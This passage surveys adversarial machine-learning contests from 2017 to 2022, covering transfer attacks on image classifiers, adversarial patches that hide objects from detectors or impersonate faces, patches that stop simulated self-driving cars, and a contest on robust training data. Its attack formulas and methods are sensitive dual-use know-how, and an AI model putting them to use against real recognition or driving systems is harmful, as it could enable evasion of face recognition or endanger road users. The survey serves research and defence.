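An attack may fool the surrogates long before it fools an unknown network, so AdvRandom used separate networks to decide when to stop. It computed its attacks on one ensemble of eight networks and tested them on another eight, which it called validation models. The program stopped when the validation models gave the correct class a probability below 1%.

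If this probability for one photograph is 60% at a budget of 4, 15% at 6 and 0.4% at 8, the program would submit the version with a budget of 8. A more difficult photograph might need 32. With a fixed budget of 16, the first photograph would be noisier than necessary and the attack on the second would fail.

### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

GoodAdv, the runner-up, was the only one of the top five not to attack the pixels directly. It took the picture's Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(x)$, multiplied the strength of each wave by a number, and transformed the result back:

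$$x^{adv} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

If every entry of $M$ is 1, the picture does not change. An entry of 1.2 makes its wave 20% stronger. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$. It adjusts the entries for high frequencies faster than those for low ones, because people are less sensitive to changes in fine detail. It applies the same $M$ to all three colour channels, which limits changes in colour.

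Multiplication cannot add a wave that the original image lacks. A picture of a smooth wall contains little fine detail, so the attack can add little fine noise to it, whereas an ordinary pixel attack can add as much noise to a wall as to a hedge. The attack was at a disadvantage because the organisers blurred images before classification, which removed high frequencies. This probably contributed to GoodAdv's success rate of only 46% in stage I.

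Two of the team's five members describe a different method in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE* (Xiang, Liu and Zheng, 2021), although they say the work was based on the contest and mention their second place. This attack separates a picture into frequency bands, uses a neural network to compress the high-frequency bands into a short code, changes the code to raise the classifier's loss, and decodes the result. It succeeded on 91.0% to 99.9% of pictures, but Xiang and colleagues tested it only with full access to the target networks, so the results do not show whether it transfers to other networks.

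### A loss that includes perception

DemiguiseWoo, in third place, put image quality into the quantity that the attack maximises:

$$\mathcal{L} = J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{LPIPS}(x^{adv}, x) - \varphi\, \mathrm{MSE}(x^{adv}, x)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values. The positive weights $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ set how heavily the attack penalises visible changes. Chen and colleagues print plus signs instead of minus signs, but maximising that sum would make the changes more visible.

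The team also used MI, DI and TI, and reduced changes along the outlines of objects. Both accounts include a vision transformer among its surrogates, but they differ on the other three. Chen and colleagues list DenseNet-201, RepVGG and GhostNet, whereas *Demiguise Attack* lists EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Wang, Wu and colleagues report that adding LPIPS to the momentum attack raised its success rate against unseen networks by 10 to 30 percentage points. The resulting perturbations are large but often look like changes in lighting or contrast. The researchers claim that people cannot see the perturbations, but they support this with example pictures rather than ratings from viewers.

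### Averaged gradients and added rotation

The fourth-placed team, Advers, tried to reduce the randomness that DI introduces, since some of the resized copies give a gradient that does not help the attack transfer. The team's method, gradient refining, averages the gradients of several copies before each step:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} W * \nabla_x J\big(D_i(x_t; p),\, y\big)$$

Each $D_i$ is a separate random resizing and padding, and $W$ is TI's smoothing kernel. Sangxia Huang had averaged gradients over random distortions in much the same way at NIPS 2017.

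Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining*, measured the gain on 5,000 pictures that Alibaba supplied. With one surrogate, a budget of 16 and 11 copies per step, averaging raised the success rate of DI and TI against three unseen networks from 60.2% to 69.3%. With momentum added, averaging raised it from 76.1% to 82.1%. The attacks were compared at the same number of steps, so gradient refining used 11 times as many gradient calculations. Momentum alone raised the rate by 16 points with almost no extra computation.

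The team nevertheless left momentum out of its contest entry because momentum made the perturbations easier to see. Instead, the team used a perturbation budget of 32, twice that of its published tests, and ran 40 steps with nine copies per step, for a total of 360 gradient calculations per surrogate.

The fifth-placed team, fangzheng00, combined MI, DI and TI, and rotated the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction before each gradient calculation. It attacked eight surrogate models, four of them adversarially trained, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 16.

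### Why the leading teams kept a pixel limit

The contest did not require a limit on how much a pixel could change, but AdvRandom, Advers and fangzheng00 all set explicit ones. DemiguiseWoo's step sizes set a limit in effect, since it took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072 on the 0 to 255 scale, which could change a pixel value by at most about 16.6.

Advers chose bounded noise after testing many kinds of attack in stage I, because it got the higher machine score. This is partly because the formula doesn't penalise LPIPS distances of up to 0.2, and its penalty for FID grows slowly. Raising FID from 10 to 40 lowers its factor from 0.975 to 0.894. If the success rate also rises from 60% to 80%, and LPIPS stays below 0.2, the score rises from 58.5 to 71.6.

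Xiang and colleagues found that a small amount of noise lowered the FID factor only slightly. With a budget of 8, white-box PGD kept the factor between 0.976 and 0.995 on five networks. Attacks designed to transfer lowered it more, with DI reducing it to between 0.835 and 0.863.

Researchers had also spent several years working on how to make bounded attacks transfer between models, while most work on attacks that change colour or style had assumed white-box access. When Liu, Zhang and Zhang tested ReColor, which changes a picture's colours, it fooled the surrogate models on 89.7% of pictures but an unseen Inception-ResNet v2 on only 9.1%. An attack that transfers so poorly would score badly in a black-box contest, however natural its pictures looked.

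### What the annotators preferred

| Team | Stage I success (%) | Stage I score | Stage II success (%) | Stage II score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96 | 81.98 | 82.76 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08 | 42.40 | 76.04 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78 | 84.69 | 76.60 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14 | 87.80 | 80.00 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26 | 71.17 | 80.00 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

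GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the five in both machine-scored stages but came second in the final. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the good visual quality of most of its pictures. They also write that GoodAdv had the lowest score in both stages, but their table shows that fangzheng00 scored slightly lower in stage II.

Other figures in the report suggest a different explanation. Dividing a machine score by the success rate gives the combined quality factor. Dividing a final score by the number of successes gives the average human mark, counting pictures that lost their meaning as zero. The report gives an average mark of 2.85 for AdvRandom and 2.3 for "the runner-up", as well as final success rates for Advers and fangzheng00. The remaining entries in the table can be calculated from these figures.

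| Team | Machine quality, stage II | Success in the final (%) | Average human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 0.91 | about 78 | 2.85 |
| GoodAdv | 0.75 | about 92 or more | 2.3 or less |
| DemiguiseWoo | 0.83 | — | — |
| Advers | 0.83 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
| fangzheng00 | 0.70 | 78.4 | 2.3 |

"The runner-up" could mean GoodAdv or the team with the second-best quality. If it means GoodAdv, that team's average mark was 2.3 and its success rate 92%. Otherwise, GoodAdv's mark was no higher than 2.3, so its success rate must have been at least 92%. Either way, the annotators did not rate GoodAdv's pictures above those of fangzheng00. GoodAdv finished three places higher because it fooled the targets more often, presumably with a stronger version of its attack than in stage II.

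AdvRandom's pictures ranked best on both the machine measures and the annotators' scores. Advers had a higher stage II factor than fangzheng00, 0.83 to 0.70, but the annotators scored fangzheng00 higher, 2.3 to 1.9. This difference is weak evidence against FID and LPIPS, because the two stages used different pictures and teams could change their settings between them. The annotators' preference is consistent with the teams' budgets, since Advers allowed changes of up to 32 and fangzheng00 only up to 16.

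Even the winner's average of 2.85 is slightly below the middle level, labelled "so so" in the instructions. AdvRandom had a lower success rate than GoodAdv or Advers but won because its pictures lost less quality.

Some teams also report final scores five times those in the results table, evidently because they did not divide by 5. GoodAdv gives 10,567.8, Advers 9,081.6 and fangzheng00 9,026.2.

Two members of GoodAdv, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, also appear in the first part of the report's author list, among Tsinghua researchers who helped to organise the contest. Xiang's name appears twice, with a different university each time. Dong and colleagues list Yang and Xiang in the same position in the report on the white-box contest. CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) lists neither of them among the faculty and student organisers.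 The reports do not explain the overlap, and an author's credit does not show that either person helped to run or judge the contest.

### How to choose the validation models

The winners later developed their method into a framework they call geometry-aware, because pictures lie at different distances from the boundary where a network's classification changes. In their paper, the perturbation budget rises in five equal steps to a maximum of 20, and each attack starts from the result of the previous one.

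Liu, Zhang and Zhang also worked out how to divide the available networks into surrogates and validation models. If the two groups are too similar, the validation models are fooled as soon as the surrogates are, and the program stops too early. They therefore measured how often attacks on each network fooled each of the others, and looked for a division with low transfer both within each group and between the groups. Divisions that did better by this measure also produced better attacks, with an average correlation strength of 0.82.

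An attack's average reward was its success rate multiplied by the average of 1 divided by the perturbation budget used. With the MI, DI and TI attack methods, choosing a budget for each picture raised the success rate against an unseen Inception-ResNet v2 from 63.9% to 69.4% and the average reward from 0.115 to 0.136. At equal average reward, the success rate rose by up to 16 percentage points.

However, this reward favours varied budgets. A fixed budget of 8 earns 0.125 per success, while using 4 on half the pictures and 16 on the other half earns an average of 0.156, even though the average budget is larger. The team also searched for the best stopping threshold by checking results on the test network, which a contest entrant could not do in the final. The annotators' marks are better evidence that the method improves pictures, because they do not depend on this reward.

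### From pixel noise to changes of style

Liu, Zhang and Zhang then applied the same procedure to an attack with no pixel limit. They started from the feature space attack, which another group had designed for white-box use. An encoder network turns the picture into feature maps $\phi(x)$, the attack rescales them, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture:

$$\tilde{\phi} = e^{\tau^{\sigma}}\big(\phi(x) - \mu\big) + e^{\tau^{\mu}} \mu$$

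The vector $\mu$ holds the average value of each feature map. Raising $\tau^{\mu}$ for a map raises its average, and raising $\tau^{\sigma}$ spreads its values further apart. In research on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, these averages and spreads describe a picture's style, while the arrangement of the values describes its content. So the attack can alter colour and texture while leaving shapes mostly in place. It can make each average or spread at most 3.5 times larger or smaller, and an additional loss term discourages changes to the content.

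The original attack fooled the unseen Inception-ResNet v2 on 12.4% of pictures. With momentum, random resizing and the adaptive limit, the new version fooled it on 58.3%.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of several networks on 1,000 pictures. The pixel and style attacks are generated using other networks, while PGD uses each network's own gradients with a budget of 4.

| Network | Clean pictures | White-box PGD | Pixel attack | Style attack |
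|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 67.6 | 39.0 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 72.2 | 41.8 | 70.7 | 40.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks | 80.3 | 52.2 | 78.7 | 47.8 |
| Swin-L, ordinary training | 99.1 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ordinary training | 99.5 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

The third network has the design that won the defence track of CAAD 2018. The transferred pixel attack lowered its accuracy by less than two points, but the style attack lowered it by more than 32. Adversarial training had made these networks robust to small changes in pixel values but not to changes in colour and texture.

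The style attack might also have made the pictures hard for people to recognise, and the paper includes no test of this with human viewers. EfficientNet-L2 still labelled 86% of the pictures correctly, so most must have kept enough of their content to be recognisable. But this figure does not show how many of the pictures that fooled the adversarially trained networks a person would have recognised.

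### Diffusion models and tests on people

Later attacks still encoded a picture, changed the code and decoded it, but used diffusion models instead of the older generators. These models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An attacker can run the process backwards from a photograph to a noisy intermediate version, change that version in the direction that raises a classifier's loss, and let the model finish the picture. Because the model learned from real photographs, it tends to replace crude noise with plausible texture. It may also alter details the attacker did not mean to change, and each picture takes many passes through a large network.

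More natural textures do not make the changes invisible. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks tested their claims on people, and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results. To address this, it proposed SCOOTER, a standard procedure for online studies in which people judge whether pictures look real.

The full study, *SCOOTER* (2025), collected more than 30,000 ratings and counted a change as imperceptible if it fell within a margin of 0.2 on the rating scale. People could easily tell attacked pictures from authentic ones, contrary to what the attacks' developers had claimed. *SCOOTER*'s test is stricter than the contest's, since a person can notice that something is wrong with a picture of a dog and still see a dog. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden image past an automatic filter may only need people to recognise what it shows.

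*SCOOTER* also proposes using the ratings to build an automatic measure that agrees with human judgement better than existing ones do. The 2021 contest must have produced a lot of suitable data, but Chen and colleagues' report contains only totals and averages. AdvRandom's pictures alone would have received about 19,000 quality marks, five for each of some 3,900 successes.

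## Contests on object detectors, faces, driving scenes and training data, 2020 to 2022

The two contests of 2021 targeted classifiers. In 2020, Alibaba and Tsinghua had run a contest against object detectors, which have to find every object in a picture. In 2022, RealAI and its partners added driving scenes and face recognition. The attackers mostly used adversarial patches, which change a small area by any amount instead of every pixel slightly. In a 2022 contest at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, entrants instead supplied training pictures, and the organisers trained the networks.

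### Computing a patch

A patch attack replaces some of a picture's pixels and leaves the rest alone:

$$x^{adv} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ holds the patch's pixel values. The attack follows the gradient much as PGD does, but it updates only $\delta$ and limits the values only to the valid range of 0 to 255, so a black pixel can turn white.

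A patch computed on one picture may fail on another. To make a reusable patch, the attacker adds up the loss over many pictures, with the patch at different sizes, positions and angles. Google researchers had made a patch of this kind that caused classifiers to label any object beside it "toaster".

*DPatch* (2018) reports that the toaster patch did not fool Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. A classifier computes one set of class scores for the whole picture, but Faster R-CNN first proposes about 20,000 regions that might contain an object and then scores each one. A patch in one corner hardly affects most of these scores.

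To hide an object, a patch must also suppress every overlapping box that the detector could report for it, not only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a detector reports boxes with a confidence above 0.3 and finds three overlapping boxes around a dog, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. Normally it reports the first and discards the others as duplicates. If a patch lowers only the first to 0.2, the detector reports the second instead. The dog goes undetected only if all three fall to 0.3 or lower.

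The attack's loss therefore has to cover many boxes at once. The second-placed team in the 2020 contest, Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, minimised

$$L = \sum_{i} \sum_{c} \max\big(0,\; s_{i,c} - t\big)$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of box $i$ for class $c$ and $t$ is the detector's threshold. A box stops contributing once all its scores are below the threshold, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that remain. If the patch itself creates a false box, that box enters the sum and the attack suppresses it too.

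### The 2020 contest on object detectors

The pictures were 1,000 everyday scenes from the COCO collection, each 500 by 500 pixels. The white-box targets were YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and the other two detectors stayed hidden. The limit of 2% of the pixels came to 5,000 per picture. For picture $x$ and detector $m$, the score was

$$S(x, x^{adv}, m) = \left(2 - \frac{\sum_k R_k}{5000}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\min\big(B(x,m),\, B(x^{adv},m)\big)}{B(x,m)}\right)$$

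Here $R_k$ is the number of pixels in patch $k$, and $B$ is the number of boxes the detector outputs. A perfect attack would approach 2 points per picture, or 2,000 points per detector.

Under this formula, an attack that changes fewer pixels can outscore one that removes more boxes. An attack that removes every box with the full 5,000 pixels scores 1, while one that removes 80% of the boxes with 1,000 pixels scores 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44.

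### Crosses, grids and votes

Several leading teams responded to this rule by using thin lines instead of solid squares. A cross made of two lines, each 3 pixels wide and 150 pixels long, covers 891 pixels, slightly fewer than the 900 in a 30-by-30 square. But the cross stretches across a whole object, so it disturbs the detector's features in many more places.

Wu and colleagues centred star shapes and grids on the detected boxes. Against YOLOv4, one horizontal and one vertical line per object removed 81% of the boxes and changed 0.45% of the pixels, scoring 1,423. A grid of four horizontal and four vertical lines removed every box but changed 1.54% of the pixels, so it scored only 1,158. The team tried several shapes on each picture and kept the one with the best score. The success rates for single shapes are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the team measured them on 52 pictures,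 too few to make small differences between shapes reliable.

The combined method removed every box in 98.3% of pictures for YOLOv4 but in only 76.5% for Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Faster R-CNN's finer feature maps, in which each value depends on a smaller part of the picture, so a local change affects fewer values. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Bao (2020), who placed fourth, points instead to the number of candidate regions. He puts it at more than 100,000 for the version of Faster R-CNN he attacked, over ten times as many as for YOLOv4.

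Bao placed a cross at the centre of each bounding box. Against YOLOv4, his attack lowered the highest confidence score in the picture. Against Faster R-CNN, this rarely removed every box, so he added a second phase that lowered the average confidence over all the regions to erase as many boxes as possible. Each step changed pixels by a whole number of brightness levels, so that saving the picture would not round any of the changes away.

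*Object Hider*, by a team that finished in the top seven, describes two ways of choosing where to put the patches. The first used a heatmap of the regions that most affected the detectors' confidence. The second attacked each detector separately for a few steps, recorded where the perturbation was largest, and chose positions by a vote across the detectors, including a third public one, EfficientDet. With solid squares, the voting method scored 1,507 and the heatmap method 1,390. The shape of the patches mattered far more than their position. Cutting the squares into grids and keeping the best version for each picture raised the voting method's score to 2,400, and adding a choice of patch sizes raised it to 3,071.

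The table gives the scores on the two white-box detectors, each out of 2,000. It leaves out the scores on the hidden detectors, so its order may differ from the contest's ranking.

| Attack | Place | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 1,563 | 1,436 | 2,999 |
| Bao | 4 | 1,610 | 1,174 | 2,784 |
| *Object Hider* | Top 7 | — | — | 3,071 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPAttack* | After the contest | 1,627 | 1,522 | 3,149 |

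Bao also reports 355.69 points out of a possible 4,000 on the two hidden detectors together, and calls this considerable transferability. That description is generous, because his YOLOv4 score implies an average pixel bonus of at least 1.61, which means the attack removed only about one box in ten from the hidden detectors. He used none of the usual methods for improving transfer.

The later attack by Huang and colleagues starts with a few grid-shaped patches where the gradients are largest, adds more where boxes remain, and repeatedly deletes the pixels that have changed least. On pictures of sheep from another collection, with at most ten patches, fixed patches placed by gradient scored 1.939 per picture over the two detectors, and the refinements raised this to 3.348. Most of the gain came from the pixel bonus, since the fixed patches had already removed about 97% of the boxes. Balancing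 the gradients of the two detectors, which the paper lists among its main contributions, added 0.003. The paper's lead over *Object Hider* on the contest pictures is uncertain. Huang and colleagues give *Object Hider* 2,760 points, which puts their attack 389 points ahead, but its own paper reports 3,071, which would cut the lead to 78.

These scores don't show that a sticker could hide a car, because the entrants computed a new pattern for every picture and changed the image file directly. A line three pixels wide would blur into its surroundings as soon as a real camera moved back, and Bao concedes that compact squares and circles are much easier to use in the physical world. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) argues that predesigned shapes limit an attack's success and slow its optimisation because they are unrelated to the object's own form.

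### Driving scenes and faces in 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Security Competition, which had three tracks, extended patch attacks to video. In the driving track, which Dong and colleagues describe, the leading teams generated patches against the object detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, using video from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the deepfake track, the leading teams worked on recognising and attributing forged faces, so it was not an attack contest.

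Hiding an object is harder in video than in the 2020 contest. A patch on a car or a road appears to grow and tilt as the camera approaches, so the same pattern has to work at many sizes and angles. An attack that hides an object in half of the frames may achieve little, because the detector still finds the object in the others.

The face recognition track used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of pictures of well-known people. A face recognition network $f$ turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system compares two photographs by the angle between their lists:

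$$\mathrm{sim}(x^{adv}, x_r) = \frac{f(x^{adv})^{\top} f(x_r)}{\lVert f(x^{adv}) \rVert\, \lVert f(x_r) \rVert}$$

The system reports a match if the similarity to the reference photograph $x_r$ exceeds a threshold. An attacker raises the similarity to another person's photograph to pass as that person, or lowers the similarity to their own to avoid recognition. Both attacks change only the pixels under the patch. This problem is closer to attacking a classifier than a detector because the attacker has to change one similarity score instead of thousands of boxes.

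Dong and colleagues cover a wide range of face models, including the compact networks MobileFaceNet and GhostNet and models trained with the ArcFace, CosFace, MagFace and AdaFace methods. An attacker has good reason to vary the network design, since *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, found that knowing the target's architecture helps black-box attacks much more than knowing its training data.

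Attacking a photograph avoids most of the difficulties of wearing a patch. *On adversarial patches* (2019) tested printed patterns worn on glasses, the nose and the forehead against an ArcFace face recognition system. The forehead sticker measured 14 by 5 centimetres and worked better the closer it was to the eyebrows. Nose stickers below a certain height failed even in image files, and larger ones still failed when worn.

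### From a fooled network to a car's behaviour

A detector's mistake matters on the road only if it changes what the car does. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that earlier work on hiding objects had tested only the AI component, without the rest of the driving system or the feedback from the car's own movement. The same criticism applies to a contest that scores detectors on video.

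Other components can correct or replace the network's output. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ControlLoc* that camera-based perception also includes tracking, which links the boxes in successive frames. A tracker can keep an object in its list for some frames after the detector loses it. The names Chen Ma and Chao Shen appear on both this paper and the 2022 competition report.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested complete driving programs in CARLA. They took three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from a public competition and left the code and settings as the developers had submitted them. The attacker knew the weights of the network that processes camera images but could not change the other sensors or the rest of the program. The patch $p$ solved

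$$\min_{p} \sum_{x} \alpha\, A\big(f(x + p)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{NPS}(p) + \gamma\, \mathrm{TV}(p) + \eta\, \mathrm{SAL}(p)$$

Here $x$ runs over camera images from several drives through the chosen place, and $x + p$ is the image with the patch drawn at the correct size and angle. The last three terms control how printable, smooth and conspicuous the patch is. The loss $A$ depends on the attacker's goal. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, the next few positions the car should pass through. To stop the car, the attacker minimises the distance between these waypoints and the car's current position, so that the planned path involves almost no movement.

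The stopping patches worked on all three agents. In three runs with TCP, the car stopped every time. A patch of random noise and one optimised without allowing for colour and lighting changes both failed. The test was easier than a real road because the researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch.

On a straight road, a patch made TCP's network predict waypoints to the left, but the car did not turn left. TCP and NEAT compare the predicted direction with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues replaced the prediction with a constant left turn, to simulate an attacker with complete control of the network, both cars still stayed in their lane. With the GPS rules disabled, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. It still failed against NEAT, probably because of the PID controller, which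 turns the waypoints into steering commands based on the current error in direction, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The researchers calculated from the routes alone that TCP's rules make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The difference between the two attacks probably comes from the information available to the backup rules. GPS points mark the route, so they can help correct a wrong turn, but they don't show whether the road ahead is clear. An attack that hides a pedestrian, the kind closest to the detector contests, would pose the same problem as the stopping attack. No GPS rule could restore the missing box, although tracking or a laser scanner might. Wong and colleagues did not test this case. They tested only three agents that rely on cameras, at two places in one town, while newer agents increasingly combine cameras with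 laser scanners.

### A contest to build the training set

In most defence contests, entrants choose the network and how to train it. In the Data-Centric Robust Learning contest, which Alibaba and Tsinghua ran with a workshop at AAAI, the organisers chose the networks and entrants supplied the training data. Under the rules (AAAI, 2022), each entrant could submit at most 50,000 labelled pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, along with settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The organisers trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on each submission and measured their accuracy on a secret test set. The top 50 entrants went on to a second stage with different networks and a new secret test set, but could not change their pictures.

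Entrants could not use adversarial training in its usual form, because they had to compute all the adversarial images beforehand, on other networks. The contest tested whether a fixed set of images could make a network more robust even if the entrant had not prepared for that network.

The secret set contained clean pictures, adversarial pictures and pictures with corruptions such as snow or blur. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by the eighth-placed team, tested one kind of training picture at a time on the official set. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the two second-stage networks.

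| Training pictures | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.2 | 62.3 | 37.6 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 76.1 |
| Random black and white pixels | 97.0 | 72.1 | 53.7 | 74.3 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 80.4 | 52.0 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| PGD, budget 16 | 52.4 | 40.7 | 70.7 | 54.6 |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 31.1 | 33.5 |

PGD pictures gave the best protection against adversarial examples but reduced accuracy on everything else. Random noise had the best average. FGSM pictures made the networks worse on all three kinds. Liu and colleagues argue that a single large step destroys too much of the original picture. Another possible reason is that an FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label in a simple way, so a network can learn to infer the label from it and then do badly on unperturbed pictures. In the end, the team combined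 PGD pictures with both kinds of noise.

The result also depends on how the three kinds of picture are weighted. The official set had 18 types of corruption and three attack settings, and clean pictures made up 4.55% of it, or one part in 22. If all 22 parts were the same size, corrupted pictures made up 82% of the set. Counting every picture equally would then give PGD training a score of about 57, below the 61 for unchanged pictures.

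*Exploiting the Potential of Datasets* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that came third out of 3,691 entrants in the first stage, scoring 98.96 points against 75.23 for the original CIFAR-10. In the second stage it came fourth out of 50, with 85.19 against 63.31. One fifth of the pictures in the entry were adversarial and the other four fifths were corrupted. The team made the adversarial pictures with momentum, random resizing, smoothed gradients and an ensemble of five networks, the same techniques that attackers used in the other contests.

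Zhong and colleagues' data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the second-stage set from 32.7% to 60.5% for adversarial pictures and from 55.1% to 83.4% for corrupted ones, but lowered it from 98.6% to 92.8% for clean ones. In their table, MobileNetV2 gained only 3.7 points on adversarial pictures and 15.9 on corrupted ones, although they write that accuracy on both rose by more than 20%.

The team drew its 50,000 pictures at random from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including the 10,000 reserved for testing, so about 8,300 of the reserved pictures would have ended up in the training data. According to Liu and colleagues, the official test pictures all came from the reserved set, so Zhong and colleagues' networks had probably trained on altered versions of most of them. The rules advised entrants against this but did not clearly forbid it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 98.96 came from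 better data and how much from the networks having already seen the pictures.

The adversarial test images also came from an ensemble of other networks, so the scores measure resistance to transfer attacks. Neither team reports a white-box test. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their gains are smaller than those of the best methods that change the model or its training.

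## How the contest methods entered later research

By 2022, contest entrants were using momentum (MI), random resizing (DI) and smoothed gradients (TI) to build attacks and to make training images for defences. Researchers outside the contests were using them too. It is hard to say how much of this the contests caused, because the methods also spread through ordinary papers, often written by the same people.

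### Papers, code and shared test pictures

Much of the contest work reached other researchers through entrants' papers. After CAAD 2018, Yash Sharma studied why the smoothed gradients in his team's winning attack worked so well, which led to the paper on low-frequency attacks. The winners of both 2021 contests published extended versions of their methods in 2022.

Entrants also reused one another's code and ideas. Sharma's team won CAAD's non-targeted track with a generator almost certainly built from the weights that iwiwi had released, and NorthWestSec credited its smoothing to toshi-k. Software libraries have since made such reuse routine. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use their library, TransferAttack, to compare more than 100 transfer attacks. Its users can run MI, DI and TI without knowing of their link to the contests.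 The first author, Xiaosen Wang, is at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, as were both members of BorderLine, which came fourth in the 2021 white-box contest. He had also written a paper with one of them, Chuanbiao Song.

Researchers still use the test pictures from NIPS 2017. In 2018, Xie and colleagues tested DI on 5,000 pictures under the competition's procedure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used the competition's pictures to attack commercial chatbots. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 1,000 pictures of the same kind, each 299 by 299 pixels with a true label and a target label. The pictures that Alibaba released in 2021 seem to have been used less. The fourth-placed team, Advers, tested its method on them, but neither the 2025 paper nor the benchmark by Wang and colleagues used them.

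A budget of 16, the largest allowed at NIPS 2017, is still the usual choice for transfer attacks on ImageNet, while CAAD's budget of 32 did not become common. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs its MI, DI and TI baselines with a budget of 16, ten steps, a decay factor of 1, a resizing probability of 0.5 and a 15 by 15 smoothing kernel, which are essentially the values from the original papers.

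Several contest defences became standard targets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023). Four of the 11 came from contest entrants: TSAIL's guided denoiser, random resizing, the feature denoising network from CAAD and the same network without denoising blocks. The guided denoiser is also one of the five defences in the 2026 benchmark, where researchers use its score more to compare attacks than to measure protection.

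### TSAIL as entrant, author and organiser

At TSAIL, contest work and research influenced each other. Two of its winning methods from 2017, the momentum attack and the guided denoiser, became papers at CVPR 2018. GeekPwn reports that a team of Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Zihao Xiao finished in the top three of every CAAD track that year. Dong and Pang published TI with colleagues in 2019, and Dong led a paper on a robustness benchmark in 2020.

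In 2021 TSAIL helped to organise both CVPR contests. The report by Dong and colleagues on the white-box contest lists Dong, Pang and their supervisor Jun Zhu among the organisers. Entrants wrote their attacks for the group's software, ARES. TSAIL, which had earlier competed in a contest, was now choosing the targets and rules for one. Its role in 2022 is less clear, since the named hosts include RealAI and Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence but not TSAIL, though Dong is the first author of that contest's report.

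Winning contests may have drawn attention to TSAIL's methods and encouraged the group to continue, but a strong research group would probably win contests and publish influential papers anyway. Dong's thesis gives some support to the second explanation. Of its four main contributions, one is MI and TI, and another is the benchmark. The other two, an attack on face recognition systems and a new form of adversarial training, have no obvious connection to a contest. Dong lists the three NIPS titles as competition awards but leaves out the CAAD results, so he evidently gave more weight to the 2017 competition.

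Cihang Xie followed a similar path without organising any of these contests. He came second in defence in 2017, published DI in 2018, won CAAD's defence track the same year and later led the research group behind AdvXL. The contests may therefore have mattered to these researchers mainly as places to test ideas against strong opponents.

### Invention, first test or wider use

| Technique | Earlier work | Main contribution of the contests |
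|---|---|---|
| Momentum with averaged logits | Momentum was already common in optimisation | First public test, at NIPS 2017 |
| Random resizing in attacks | Resizing as a defence, and Huang's random distortions, both at NIPS 2017 | Source of the idea in 2017; wider use in 2018 and 2021 |
| Smoothed gradients | toshi-k's entry at NIPS 2017 | Probably invention in 2017; first strong targeted results at CAAD |
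| Generators trained in advance | Baluja and Fischer's proposal of 2017 | Large-scale test in 2017; a win with reused weights at CAAD |
| Feature denoising | Non-local means, a method for cleaning photographs | Test against 48 unknown attacks at CAAD |
| Biased starting points for white-box attacks | Output-diversified initialisation | Invention, in the white-box contest of 2021 |

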